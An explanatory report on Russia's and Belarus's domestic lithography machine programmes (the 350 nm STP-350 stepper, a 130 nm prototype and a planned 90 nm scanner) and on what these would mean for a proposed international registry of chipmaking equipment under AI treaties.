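# Lithography Machine Programmes in Russia and Other States Outside the Main Suppliers

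## What does a lithography machine do, and why would an AI treaty register them?

A lithography machine prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chipmakers cannot produce modern chips in quantity without one, and almost all the machines in use come from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan. Russia, working with Belarus, is building its own machines for chip generations of the 1990s and early 2000s. A few other states and new firms are also trying to build them. China's programme is much larger and is a separate subject.

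Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised processors (AI chips), and the few plants that make those chips depend on lithography machines. Researchers who have drafted international agreements to limit AI therefore pay some attention to the machines as well as the chips, and a few propose an international record of the machines, here called a registry. ASML's files already contain much of this information for the machines it sold, but somebody would have to compile it from scratch for any machine that a state built itself.

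### From mask to wafer

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern of one chip layer. The optics shrink the image and focus it on a coated wafer, where the light chemically changes the coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy beside the first. Each printed area is called a field. Once the whole wafer is exposed, other equipment develops the coating and etches or treats the silicon underneath. The wafer then returns with a fresh coating for the next layer.

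Nikon's data sheet for a machine in its current range, *NSR-2205iL1 5x Reduction i-line Stepper*, lists a field of 22 by 22 millimetres and a reduction of five to one. The pattern on the mask is therefore up to 110 millimetres on a side, and a line 350 nanometres (nm) wide on the wafer is 1,750 nm wide on the mask. A wafer 200 millimetres across has room for about 50 whole fields of this size.

This Nikon machine is a stepper, which exposes one whole field at a time while the wafer stands still. A scanner instead sweeps a slit of light across each field. Canon says that in its scanners the mask stage moves at high speed in step with the wafer stage. The course slides *EXP Tools* explain that the ratio of the two speeds must equal the reduction of the lens, so with a four-to-one reduction the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer. Because the lens needs to form a near-perfect image only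 within the slit, a scanner can practically expose a larger field, typically about 25 by 32 millimetres. However, its two heavy stages must stay synchronised to within nanometres while both are moving. A stepper is simpler, so a builder with little experience has good reason to begin with one.

### What sets the smallest feature

Resolution is the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure. ASML gives the standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

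R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the resolution and λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, which ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* defines as a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. Larger and more precise optics have a higher NA. k1 is a coefficient for the rest of the process, including the coating, the design of the mask and the way light strikes the mask. It cannot physically go below 0.25, and the process becomes harder to control as a plant pushes k1 closer to that limit.

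Nikon's stepper uses 365 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 0.45. Dividing the wavelength by the aperture gives 811 nm. Nikon rates the machine at 350 nm, so k1 is 350 / 811, or about 0.43. At the physical limit, a k1 of 0.25, the same lens and lamp would print features of about 203 nm.

The gap between those two figures matters for anyone keeping a record of machines. An inspector could in principle check wavelength and aperture, because they are properties of the hardware. The resolution on a data sheet also depends on an assumed k1, and so on an assumption about the plant's skill. Identical machines can therefore print different sizes at different plants, and two builders quoting the same resolution may have built rather different lenses.

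The industry has advanced largely by using light of shorter wavelengths. ASML's *Light & lasers* sets out the sequence. The first machines used mercury lamps, filtered to give blue light at 436 nm, which printed features of about 1,000 nm. Next came ultraviolet light at 365 nm (the "i-line"), also from mercury lamps, which eventually printed features of 220 nm. These lamps were followed by excimer lasers, gas lasers in which two elements that do not normally combine form short-lived molecules that give off deep ultraviolet light as they break up. Krypton and fluorine produce light at 248 nm, and machines using it now print features as small as 80 nm. Argon and fluorine produce light at 193 nm, which has printed features as small as 38 nm.

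A new lamp or laser provides only part of that improvement. If Nikon's stepper switched from 365 nm to 193 nm light but kept the same aperture and k1, the formula would give 185 nm, not 38 nm. The rest came from better optics and a lower k1. Even at the physical limit of k1, printing 38 nm with 193 nm light requires an aperture of at least 1.27. No lens working in air can exceed 1, so makers fill the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, a method called immersion. A programme that obtains a suitable laser therefore still needs immersion optics and a low k1 to print 38 nm.

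Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm, is the latest step and prints the finest layers of today's leading chips. ASML makes it by firing a laser at a stream of molten tin droplets, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across. The laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a glowing plasma. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the whole optical path is in a vacuum and uses mirrors, including a mirrored mask.

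A node is the name of a chip generation, such as 130 nm or 28 nm. Older node names corresponded loosely to a dimension on the chip, but recent ones match no measured size. The term often causes confusion because a "130 nm machine" might be one that resolves 130 nm or one meant for plants at the 130 nm node. A registry would need to record which.

### Why resolution is not enough

Nikon's *Semiconductor Lithography Systems* notes that a plant changes masks tens of times to make one chip, and that the wafer and mask must line up each time. Overlay is the accuracy with which one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath. Nikon gives the NSR-2205iL1's overlay as 70 nm or better, a fifth of the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. If the error were as large as that feature, a contact meant to land on a wire could miss it entirely, even if the machine had printed both sharply.

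The machine needs an optional extra to achieve the 70 nm figure, which measures how accurately it aligns a new layer with one it printed earlier. Alignment is usually worse when a plant prints the two layers on different machines, because each lens distorts the image slightly differently. Announcements of new machines often give an overlay figure without stating such conditions, which makes it hard to compare with other figures.

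Throughput is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour, printing one layer on each. Every wafer returns for each layer, so the output of finished wafers is far lower. For a chip with 30 printed layers, a machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour without pause completes the equivalent of 2,400 wafers in a 30-day month. At 10 wafers an hour it would complete 240, which is enough for samples and some military or scientific orders but too few to sustain a commercial plant.

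Improving one of these properties tends to worsen another. A faster stage is harder to position, and a longer exposure gives a cleaner image but reduces the number of wafers processed per hour. Nikon says the highly difficult part is combining them at a high level in one machine. A laboratory that has printed one fine line has shown only resolution, which matters when assessing claims about new machines.

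A chip plant needs its best machine only for the critical layers, whose features are too fine for its other machines to print. It can print coarser layers on older, cheaper machines. This is one reason Nikon's *Products and Technology* still lists a 365 nm stepper beside 248 nm, 193 nm and immersion scanners. Nikon sells the stepper mainly for making power chips, communications chips and tiny mechanical devices, and as a replacement for worn-out machines.

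### What the suppliers' records would give a registry

A registry could start from sales records for most of the world's lithography machines. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used machines in 2025, after 380 new and 38 used in 2024. These numbers are small by the standards of arms control, and tracking a few hundred large machines a year, each sold under contract to a known buyer, is much easier than tracking millions of chips.

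Public figures partly break down the total by country. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives China's share of ASML's unit sales as 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. A registry would need much more detail, including each machine's serial number, model and address. ASML must already have these details for every machine it delivers, but they are commercial secrets, so an agreement would have to oblige the company or its government to hand them over. The figures for used sales are also incomplete, since they leave out machines that chipmakers and dealers resell among themselves.

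Service records would help keep a register of machines current. A history of visits and spare parts shows that a machine is still in place, that somebody is running it, and perhaps how heavily, whereas a delivery note shows only where it went on one day. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from what it calls installed base management, which heise online's *Lithography systems* explains as maintenance and upgrades of machines already delivered. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes the growth in this business to more machines in the field, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades.

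Component makers and governments also hold records. Zeiss, for example, has supplied the optics for all of ASML's machines since the late 1980s. Governments' records are export licences, which cover more than the most advanced machines. Nikon states that nobody may export even its 350 nm stepper without official authorisation.

In the same data sheet, Nikon advertises the stepper as built from general-purpose, commercially available components, so that owners can obtain parts easily for many years. The easier it is to repair a machine without its maker, the less anyone can learn from the maker's service records. Those records probably cover older machines worst, and older machines are the ones a small programme is most likely to own or copy.

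### What treaty proposals say about chipmaking equipment

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of such a treaty. It would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. The monitoring requirement would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (16 "H100-equivalents"). The scheme would fail if unmonitored plants supplied new chips, so the draft also covers production. A technical body would monitor the plants that make AI chips, as well as "key inputs", with the stated aim of preventing an unmonitored supply chain. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop.

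The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than AI chips. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, after an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. For non-members, the presumption is refusal for both chips and equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a plant goes on producing chips for many. They particularly worry about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry under the agreement's protection, and then withdraws.

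This argument is persuasive for machines that are sold or transferred, but the draft treaty's rules on sale and transfer would not cover a machine that a state builds for its own use. Only the broader duty to monitor key inputs would apply, and the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. The draft also defines equipment, including lithography machines, by its use in making AI chips, which it defines as a subset of chips made at the 28 nm node or better. A machine used only in a 130 nm plant would therefore not be covered, but the same machine would be if a plant used it for the coarse layers of a 28 nm AI chip.

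*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a registry. An international body would keep a secure register of regulated chipmaking items, backed by mandatory declarations, tamper-resistant transfer records, on-site inspections, and penalties when an inventory does not match. EUV machines are in the top tier, along with key optics and lasers. The list does not include older kinds of lithography machine, though it is open-ended and would need regular updating.

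*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) borrows from nuclear inspection, where states declare their material and inspectors check the accounts. Each state would tell an international organisation which cutting-edge AI chips it has, where they are, their specifications and how each one is individually marked, and would report the same details for its chip-making machines. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines at declared plants, check the layout of buildings for hidden rooms, and watch what goes in and out. To find secret plants, states would rely on satellites and other national intelligence, short-notice inspections of suspect sites, and monitoring of suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases. Baker presents the scheme to show that proven methods could be adapted, and calls it "not a policy suggestion". It is still the most specific account available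 of what a register entry for a chip-making machine might contain.

Other work covers the machines in less detail but helps in judging whether a registry is worthwhile. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that tracking new AI chips is feasible because few plants and equipment suppliers are involved, and that it would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. Barnett classes losing that ability as difficult to reverse. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls control of chipmaking equipment the most upstream point of enforcement. Ansari rates monitoring and equipment restrictions as deployable now and comprehensive control of production as somewhat further off.

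Most people who work on these agreements, however, have not made equipment a priority. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and only two include export controls on equipment for chip plants. They argue that a plant able to make frontier AI chips would today be too large and complex to keep secret, and that hidden stocks of existing chips will defeat inspections well before hidden plants do. They expect equipment tracking to become more useful as dangerous systems need less computing power. On this evidence, registering every lithography machine would be mainly a precaution, and the case for it is weakest for the oldest types.

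### The baseline problem

All of these schemes depend to some degree on the suppliers. Baker's search for secret plants includes monitoring what equipment makers sell, and Barnett is optimistic because there are few of them. A domestically built machine involves no orders, deliveries or service visits from ASML, Nikon or Canon. Purchases of lasers, glass or precision stages may still reveal it, but a state can make some of those parts itself and buy others for unrelated purposes.

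*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a general method for AI chips, which is to locate them at an initial point in time and then keep them under observation. A lithography registry would likewise start with a baseline, the first verified account of which machines a state has and can build, and judge later changes against it. The baseline problem is how to establish that account when the state built the machines itself, no outside supplier can confirm the number, and little about the programme is public. What a state can build is harder to establish than what it has, because it involves prototypes, half-finished machines, stocks of lenses and the people who know how to assemble them. If the first count misses a working machine, later checks that look only for changes will not find it. If the count includes a machine that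 existed only in an announcement, its absence at the next inspection will look like a diversion.

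## Which optical machines have Russia and Belarus built?

Russia's recent lithography machines are a stepper for 350 nm features, now on sale, and a 130 nm prototype that was due to start acceptance tests in autumn 2026. In September 2026, the government was still choosing a contractor for a third machine, a 90 nm scanner. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), a company in Moscow's chipmaking district, developed the first two with Planar, a Belarusian maker of chip production equipment. Almost all the public information comes from ZNTC's director, Russian officials, and news sites that quote them or the state contract. There appear to be no independent measurements of either machine.

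### The 350 nm stepper

ZNTC sells the first machine as the Progress STP-350. www1.ru (2026), a Russian news site, gives its wavelength as 365 nm. It exposes 63 wafers an hour if they are 150 millimetres across, or 43 if they are 200 millimetres, the largest size it accepts. Dexter (2026), in *Россия запускает литографы в серию*, an article on the technology site iXBT.com, gives the field size as 22 by 22 millimetres. For a chip with 30 printed layers, 43 wafers an hour without pause is about 1,000 finished wafers a month. That is low for a commercial plant but probably adequate for a specialised one.

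This is very close to the specification of Nikon's NSR-2205iL1. Both machines use 365 nm light, print 350 nm features and have the same field. The main difference is that Nikon uses a mercury lamp and ZNTC uses a solid-state laser, which produces light from a solid material instead of a gas. ZNTC's general director, Anatoly Kovalev, said in www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd* that the laser is more powerful and durable than a lamp and has a narrower spectrum. The narrower spectrum reduces blur, because a lens bends each wavelength slightly differently. However, the laser does not by itself make the smallest feature smaller, because its wavelength is the same as the lamp's.

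None of the public descriptions of the STP-350 gives its numerical aperture or overlay, two important specifications. Nikon states both for its stepper, and Canon does so for the FPA-5550iZ2, a more capable machine that uses the same wavelength.

| | Progress STP-350 | Nikon NSR-2205iL1 | Canon FPA-5550iZ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source (365 nm) | solid-state laser | mercury lamp | mercury lamp |
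| Smallest feature | 350 nm | 350 nm | 350 nm or less |
| Numerical aperture | not public | 0.45 | 0.45–0.57 |
| Field | 22 × 22 mm | 22 × 22 mm | 26 × 33 mm |
| Overlay | not public | 70 nm | 15 nm |

The resolution formula gives a rough estimate of the aperture the lens needs: about 0.45 if ZNTC assumes the same k1 as Nikon, 0.43, or 0.63 if it assumes a less demanding k1 of 0.6.

The missing overlay figure seems the most serious gap in the published specification, since a working chip needs accurately aligned layers as well as fine resolution. Overlay can't be calculated from a formula, but C2MI's *5X Stepper Aligner*, an equipment page from a Canadian research centre, lists an alignment accuracy of 50 nm for another 350 nm stepper, so a buyer would probably expect between 50 and 70 nm.

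The Russian machine's throughput is well below that of current Western machines. ASML's XT:400L also uses 365 nm light, and ASML's *Mercury vapor light source* lists its throughput as at least 250 wafers (200 mm) an hour, nearly six times the Russian figure. The XT:400L prints features down to 220 nm with a numerical aperture of 0.65 and special illumination.

The basic STP-350 costs 392 million roubles before tax, or about $5 million at a rounded rate of 80 roubles to the dollar. Extended service and an additional five-year warranty bring the price to 561 million roubles, or about $7 million. Dexter writes that comparable foreign machines cost 40–60% more but does not name them.

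www1.ru compares the STP-350 with machines for the 130 nm node, which cost $8 million from the Chinese maker SMEE and $10 million to $15 million from Canon, Nikon and ASML. Those machines are more capable and expose 120 to 180 wafers an hour. Per wafer of hourly throughput, the STP-350 costs about $114,000 when running 200-millimetre wafers, compared with about $83,000 for the ASML machine and $67,000 for the SMEE machine. But sanctions prevent Russian plants from ordering new machines from ASML, Nikon or Canon, so price probably matters less to them than being able to get a machine.

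### From prototype to first customer

The machine's existence became public in May 2024, when Vasily Shpak, a deputy minister of industry and trade, told the news agency TASS that Russia had assembled it and was testing it in Zelenograd. Shilov reported the statement for Tom's Hardware in *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool* and estimated that the machine was about 30 years behind the industry. Shpak called it a scanner, but later descriptions fit a stepper. The development work was accepted in December 2024.

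Moscow's mayor, Sergey Sobyanin, announced the machine on 23 March 2025. He said that it already had a confirmed customer and that ZNTC was adapting its processes to meet the customer's requirements, according to *The first Russian photolithograph with a resolution of 350 nanometers was created* (2025), a press release from Technopolis Moscow, the economic zone where ZNTC is based. Six months later, www1.ru (2025) reported a contract to supply, install and commission one of the machines. By April 2026, Kovalev was saying that sales had begun, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*.

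The most specific account of deliveries is CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа* (2026), published in September. It reports that Mapper, a Moscow maker of tiny mechanical sensors owned through the state corporation Rostec, is due to receive the first series-built machine in December 2026. The second is to go to a company in the Element group, the customer from September 2025. CNews, a Russian technology news site, relied on unnamed sources close to the company and the ministry. ZNTC declined to comment, and neither buyer replied. But at a trade fair earlier in the year, a ZNTC production manager had mentioned two commercial contracts.

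As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that ZNTC had handed over the machine. Delivery was promised for that month, so the deadline had not yet passed.

The promised delivery date of December 2026 is a little hard to reconcile with ZNTC's terms. A machine takes about 18 months to build after the customer pays half the price in advance, so that date implies a payment around June 2025. The Element contract became public only in September 2025, which on the same terms would put Element's machine in about March 2027 at the earliest. Mapper may have paid earlier without any announcement, ZNTC may have started building before it had an order, or Mapper may receive a reworked prototype. The number of STP-350s in existence depends on which explanation is correct. At least one has existed since 2024, and up to two more should be under construction.

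Even if the December delivery takes place, the 350 nm machine will be about two years behind its original schedule, measured by the first series delivery. Shpak had earlier said that production of 350 nm equipment would begin in 2024 and of 130 nm equipment in 2026, according to a news item on laser.nsc.ru.

### The 130 nm prototype

Work on the second machine began well before the first appeared in public. The Ministry of Industry and Trade allotted 5.7 billion roubles to develop equipment for chips of 130 to 65 nm by 2026, and russianelectronics.ru reported that ZNTC was the only bidder. CNews' *Производитель первого российского литографа оштрафован на сотню миллионов за срыв сроков* (2026) dates the resulting contract to 2 December 2021, citing state contract records. The contract is worth 5.55 billion roubles and has a deadline of 31 December 2026. The higher figure was probably the budget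 and the lower one the agreed price. The change in the target is more significant, since recent accounts of the project mention only 130 nm.

ZNTC was due to finish the third stage of the contract by 31 March 2026, but reported it ready only on 10 July, and the parties signed the acceptance certificate on 7 August. The ministry demanded a penalty of 138.97 million roubles. Kovalev blamed sanctions and said the project as a whole would still finish on time.

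An October 2026 amendment sets one type of fine at 0.25% of this stage's price, or 6.15 million roubles, which implies that the stage is worth about 2.46 billion roubles, or 44% of the whole contract. The penalty is a little under 6% of the stage's price. These documents deserve more trust than the announcements because the ministry and ZNTC had opposing interests in how late the work was.

It is less certain what ZNTC had built by August. CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026) reported that a prototype existed for wafers up to 200 millimetres across, and that ZNTC had developed basic manufacturing processes on it. However, the items it lists from this stage are two prototype lasers, masks, test structures and a stand for measuring lenses, with no complete stepper or lens.

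The contract papers that CNews described in November 2026 also leave it unclear whether anyone has yet exposed a wafer with the complete machine, using its own 193 nm laser and its own lens. They provide for setting up the prototype laser at NM-Tech, a chip plant in Zelenograd, and the stepper on ZNTC's own premises. NM-Tech already has ASML machines, which it has pledged as security for a loan, according to CNews' *Таинственный российский завод перезаложил свое оборудование для производства чипов на десятки миллиардов* (2026). The separate sites may simply reflect a sequence of steps, with the laser joining the stepper later.

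The acceptance tests should resolve that. The industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said on 28 September 2026 that they would start that autumn and finish by the end of the year (РИА Новости, *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров*, 2026). In mid-November Kovalev still described completion as in the future.

### Which laser, and what lens would it need?

The contract requires a machine that uses light of 193 and 248 nm. Both prototype excimer lasers operate at 193 nm, so ZNTC seems to have settled on the shorter wavelength for now.

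The choice of laser largely determines how difficult the lens will be to make. Rearranging the resolution formula gives the aperture needed for a given feature size:

NA = k1 × λ / R

For 130 nm features, the results are as follows.

| k1 | Aperture at 248 nm | Aperture at 193 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.43 (as for Nikon's stepper) | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.89 |

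To print 130 nm at Nikon's k1 of 0.43, a 248 nm machine needs an aperture of 0.82, while a 193 nm machine needs only 0.64. A plant with less control over its process, working at a k1 of 0.6, could not print 130 nm with 248 nm light because it would need an aperture above 1, which is impossible for a lens working in air. The shorter wavelength therefore suits a group with little experience of high-aperture lenses. Its drawbacks are a more difficult laser and a much smaller choice of lens materials, since ordinary optical glass absorbs light at 193 nm.

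The label "130 nm" describes such a machine only loosely. With 193 nm light and an aperture of 0.64, a skilled plant with a k1 of 0.30 would print features of about 90 nm. The Russian sources use the label for both the chip generation and the resolution, and ZNTC has not published the aperture.

The laser comes from Lassard, a Russian group of companies. In www1.ru's *В ГК «Лассард» разработан первый российский лазер для литографии* (2024), Shpak said that the laser would be tested at ZNTC in 2025 and that series production of at least five a year would begin after 2026. Shpak also said that only Cymer in the United States and Gigaphoton in Japan had independently developed such lasers and were producing them. Alikhanov repeated the claim about the two countries in September 2026 and said that the Russian lasers had passed through testing. Neither published the properties that matter most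 to a chip plant, such as the laser's power, spectral width and lifetime in pulses.

The 2024 article also says that ZNTC would install the laser on the 350 nm machine, which could then make 130 nm chips. At Nikon's aperture and k1, the shorter wavelength would reduce the smallest feature only to about 185 nm, so the machine also needs a new lens, which is probably the harder part of the upgrade.

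### When could deliveries begin?

ZNTC plans to start series deliveries of the 130 nm machine in 2027. heise online's *Chip production* suggested that machines would be ready to use in 2027 or 2028. In *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, Shilov (2026) considers volume production unlikely before 2029 and puts the machine 25 years behind modern equipment.

The history of the 350 nm stepper supports the later date. Its first series delivery was promised for about 31 months after the announcement that Russia had assembled it. The same interval after the acceptance of the 130 nm stage in August 2026 ends in March 2029. Measured from the end of development, the interval for the 350 nm machine is 24 months, which would put its successor's first series delivery in December 2028 if ZNTC finishes development on time. The second machine is also more difficult, so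 the interval could well be longer.

ZNTC could still deliver one machine in 2027 by handing over the prototype or a machine it had started before receiving an order. But if ZNTC needs 18 months after an advance payment, as it does for the simpler machine, a customer who paid in January 2027 would wait until the middle of 2028. Shilov's estimate and ZNTC's promise could both be right, because Shilov is writing about volume production and ZNTC has promised only that deliveries will start.

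Production costs are another reason to expect small numbers. Planar's general director, Sergei Avakov, said that setting up production of a stepper costs five to ten times as much as developing it, largely because making high-aperture lenses takes a lot of specialised equipment. His remarks appear in *Площадка, где можно опробовать оборудование для микроэлектроники в реальных производственных условиях*, a Russian trade magazine's report on a visit to the company (Ковалевский, 2022). If that ratio held for the 130 nm machine, a development contract of 5.55 billion roubles would imply another 28 to 56 billion for production, though some of that spending may already be in the development budget or in Planar's. Avakov concluded that such an investment pays off only with a fairly large series, but the 350 nm machine has only two known buyers.

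### The 90 nm scanner

In September 2024, Alikhanov was promising the 130 nm machine for 2026, and a project for 90 to 65 nm was to follow, according to www1.ru's *In the future, it is planned to reach a topology*. Two years later, he said that the technical specification for a 90 nm scanner was ready and that a contractor was being selected. Nothing public suggests that anyone has begun to build the scanner.

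The specification requires advances in both resolution and stage control. Printing 90 nm features with 193 nm light at a k1 of 0.43 requires a numerical aperture of 0.92, which is very high for a lens working in air. Lowering k1 to 0.35 would reduce the required aperture to 0.75. The machine must also be a scanner, so its builders have to synchronise two moving stages, which neither of the steppers required.

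The 130 nm contract allowed five years. A 90 nm contract of the same length, signed at the start of 2027, would end around the end of 2031, and the first series machine would come later. The new project may go faster because the laser already exists, or slower because ZNTC was the only bidder in 2021 and its staff would be finishing one machine while starting another.

### Planar, and the question of who built the machines

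Minsk was a Soviet centre for the optical equipment used in chipmaking. When the Soviet Union broke up, much of that expertise remained in Belarus, while many of its customers were in Russia. Planar, which dates from the Soviet era, had delivered more than 20 steppers for 800 nm features to Russia by 2022, its deputy director, Vladimir Plebanovich, told Ковалевский. A full declaration by Russia would have to include those machines too, and they probably outnumber everything ZNTC will build in the next few years.

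Planar also offered steppers for 500 and 350 nm in 2022, though only with a limited field, which qualifies the claim of a "first" 350 nm machine. When Kovalev presented the STP-350 in 2025, he compared it with an earlier machine, probably one of Planar's, that had a field of 3.2 by 3.2 millimetres and took 150-millimetre wafers. The new field has 47 times the area. To cover a 150-millimetre wafer, the older machine would need roughly 1,600 exposures and the new one fewer than 40. The smallest feature is the same size, but the optics are a real advance because the lens must keep the image sharp across a much wider field.

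Planar's record is strongest in mask-making equipment. It told Ковалевский that it had sold mask repair systems to the American company Photronics and to plants in mainland China and Taiwan, and that a large Taiwanese mask maker had bought one after about a year of tests against American and Japanese rivals. If Planar's account is right, the company can build precision optical machinery that demanding customers choose over the alternatives. That would not establish that it can build a competitive stepper, which needs a large high-aperture lens and much higher throughput.

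No public document sets out how ZNTC and Planar divide the work, but several facts suggest that much of the hardware is Belarusian. ZNTC entered the chip-equipment business only in 2021. In 2022 Planar was already developing a full-field 350 nm stepper and preparing lens-assembly equipment for series production of full-field 350 nm and 130 nm steppers. It expected to finish that preparation in 2025 or 2026. ZNTC now presents the same two machines, on much the same schedule.

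However, ZNTC holds the state contract, pays the penalties and sells the product. It also made the stand for testing lenses, and the contract calls for the 130 nm stepper to be set up at its site. Most likely, Planar designs and builds a large part of each stepper, while ZNTC integrates the Russian laser, develops the manufacturing process and deals with customers. This is an inference from the two companies' histories and could be wrong.

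Officials have described the result differently on different occasions. Sobyanin said in 2025 that Russia had become one of fewer than ten countries able to create such equipment, and the press release carrying his statement mentioned an unnamed Belarusian partner. Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said in September 2026 that the two countries had made the 130 nm prototype jointly (Dexter, 2026, *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*). CNews quotes the acceptance certificate for the same machine as stating that no domestic or Belarusian equivalent exists.

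The confusion predates this project. In *Оптико-механическое оборудование для бездефектного изготовления фотошаблонов*, published in a Russian magazine, Аваков, Дрогун and colleagues (2016) described mask-making equipment from KBTEM-OMO, a Minsk company, and called it "domestic".

It would be safer for a registry to record where each machine's lens, stages and laser came from and where final assembly took place, rather than which state built it. An agreement to set up such a registry would need both Russia and Belarus as members. If only Russia joined, inspectors could count the finished machines in Zelenograd but still have no access to the Belarusian workshop that may be able to make more.

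### Lenses, stages and lasers

There is little public information about components. The best evidence about the lenses is Planar's plan to equip itself to assemble and centre them. There is no public information on who makes the glass or the special materials that the 193 nm machine needs to transmit its light. ZNTC's test stand shows that it can measure a finished lens at the working wavelengths, which is necessary but far from sufficient for making good lenses.

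Planar probably makes the stages. Avakov said in 2022 that adapting its equipment to 300-millimetre wafers would mainly require a positioning system with longer travel and a different loader, and that Planar had not adapted most of its machines because Russia and Belarus had no 300-millimetre plants. A company that can offer such a change at short notice presumably controls the design of its stages, though the motors, sensors and bearings inside them could be imported.

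The excimer laser's named maker is Lassard, but none of the announcements about the STP-350 identifies the source of its solid-state laser.

ZNTC's statements suggest that it still relies on some foreign goods. The acceptance certificate for the 130 nm stage emphasizes the use of Russian materials and a light source of ZNTC's own design. But Kovalev attributed that stage's delay to foreign suppliers applying sanctions to ZNTC, which is on the European Union's restricted list. The company must therefore have been trying to buy something abroad, either parts for the machine or equipment for making and testing it. The September 2025 announcement of the first 350 nm contract also described "fully localized" machines as a goal for the 90 nm generation.

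## Which plants would use these machines, and what else do they need?

The first customer for the STP-350 is a small Moscow sensor plant that could do a year's printing on it in a few weeks. Russia's larger chip plants already work at finer nodes than 350 nm, on machines that ASML designed in the 1990s and early 2000s, so the new stepper is useful to them mainly for coarse layers. For the next several years, Russian chip production will probably depend more on the condition of those imported machines than on anything ZNTC delivers. The plants also need many other kinds of equipment, much of it still foreign.

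### The first two buyers

Mapper makes micromechanical devices, which are tiny sensing or moving structures etched into silicon. According to Mapper LLC, the Dutch firm Mapper Lithography founded the company in 2012 to make electron lenses for the Dutch firm's machines, with financial support from Rusnano, a Russian state technology investor. The Dutch newspaper NRC reports that the parent went bankrupt at the end of 2018. Astron, a company in Rostec's Shvabe holding, has owned the plant since April 2022. CNews reports that Astron and Mapper are part of a ministry project to mass-produce infrared sensors for drones and thermal imagers.

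The plant has about 70 specialists and 1,500 square metres of clean rooms, and can process up to 5,000 wafers a year, each 100 millimetres across. Even if every wafer needed ten printed layers, the plant would make only 50,000 exposures a year. The STP-350 can expose 63 of the larger 150-millimetre wafers an hour. At that rate, the year's work would take about 800 hours, or 33 days of continuous running.

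Mapper also already has a stepper. In an undated interview with Nanoindustry, a Russian trade magazine, Mapper's director at the time, Denis Shamiryan, listed an ASML PAS 5500/275D among the plant's tools. Accelerometers and gyroscopes then made up 95% of the plant's Russian orders, and it was processing about 2,500 wafers a year. Mapper probably wants the Russian machine as a replacement or a spare, since ASML can no longer service the old one. As a state-owned plant, Mapper may also be a convenient first customer for a state-funded machine. In either case, the order is weak evidence of wider demand.

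ZNTC has published throughput figures only for 150- and 200-millimetre wafers, so it is unclear whether its machine can handle Mapper's 100-millimetre wafers. Mapper's ASML stepper evidently handles them, though it belongs to a family designed for 200-millimetre wafers, so ZNTC can presumably adapt its machine too. Otherwise Mapper would have to change the rest of its line.

The second buyer is Otraslevye Resheniya ("Industry Solutions"), a company in the Element group. Element has not said which plant will house the machine. Its best-known plant is Mikron, in Zelenograd, but Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* points out that Mikron works at 250 to 90 nm and could use a 350 nm machine only for non-critical layers.

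### What the main plants run now

| Plant | Largest wafers | Nodes | Wafers processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper, Moscow | 100 mm | none (micromechanical devices) | up to 5,000 a year |
| Mikron, Zelenograd | 200 mm | 250 to 90 nm; 65 nm by one account | probably most of Russia's 8,000 a month |
| NM-Tech, Zelenograd | 200 mm | 250 and 130 nm; 90 nm in development | 3,000 or 15,000 a month planned |
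| Integral, Minsk | 200 mm at most | about 350 nm and coarser | unclear |

Mikron is Russia's main producer on 200-millimetre wafers. The 65 nm figure comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, whose list does not distinguish between what a plant sells in volume and what it has only demonstrated. Most other accounts list nothing finer than 90 nm. Mikron may be short of money. CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026) reports that it pledged property and equipment against loans of 11.6 billion roubles, most of which refinanced older debt. Mikron's parent company lent it another 380 million roubles, slightly less than the price of one basic STP-350.

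NM-Tech is the successor to Angstrem-T, a Zelenograd company that went bankrupt before its plant reached full production. TrendForce says the bankrupt company was Angstrem, an older chipmaker with a similar name, but the plant it describes, which uses 200-millimetre wafers for 250 to 90 nm chips, sounds more like Angstrem-T's. NM-Tech says it has mastered the 250 and 130 nm processes and expects its plant to reach full capacity in 2028.

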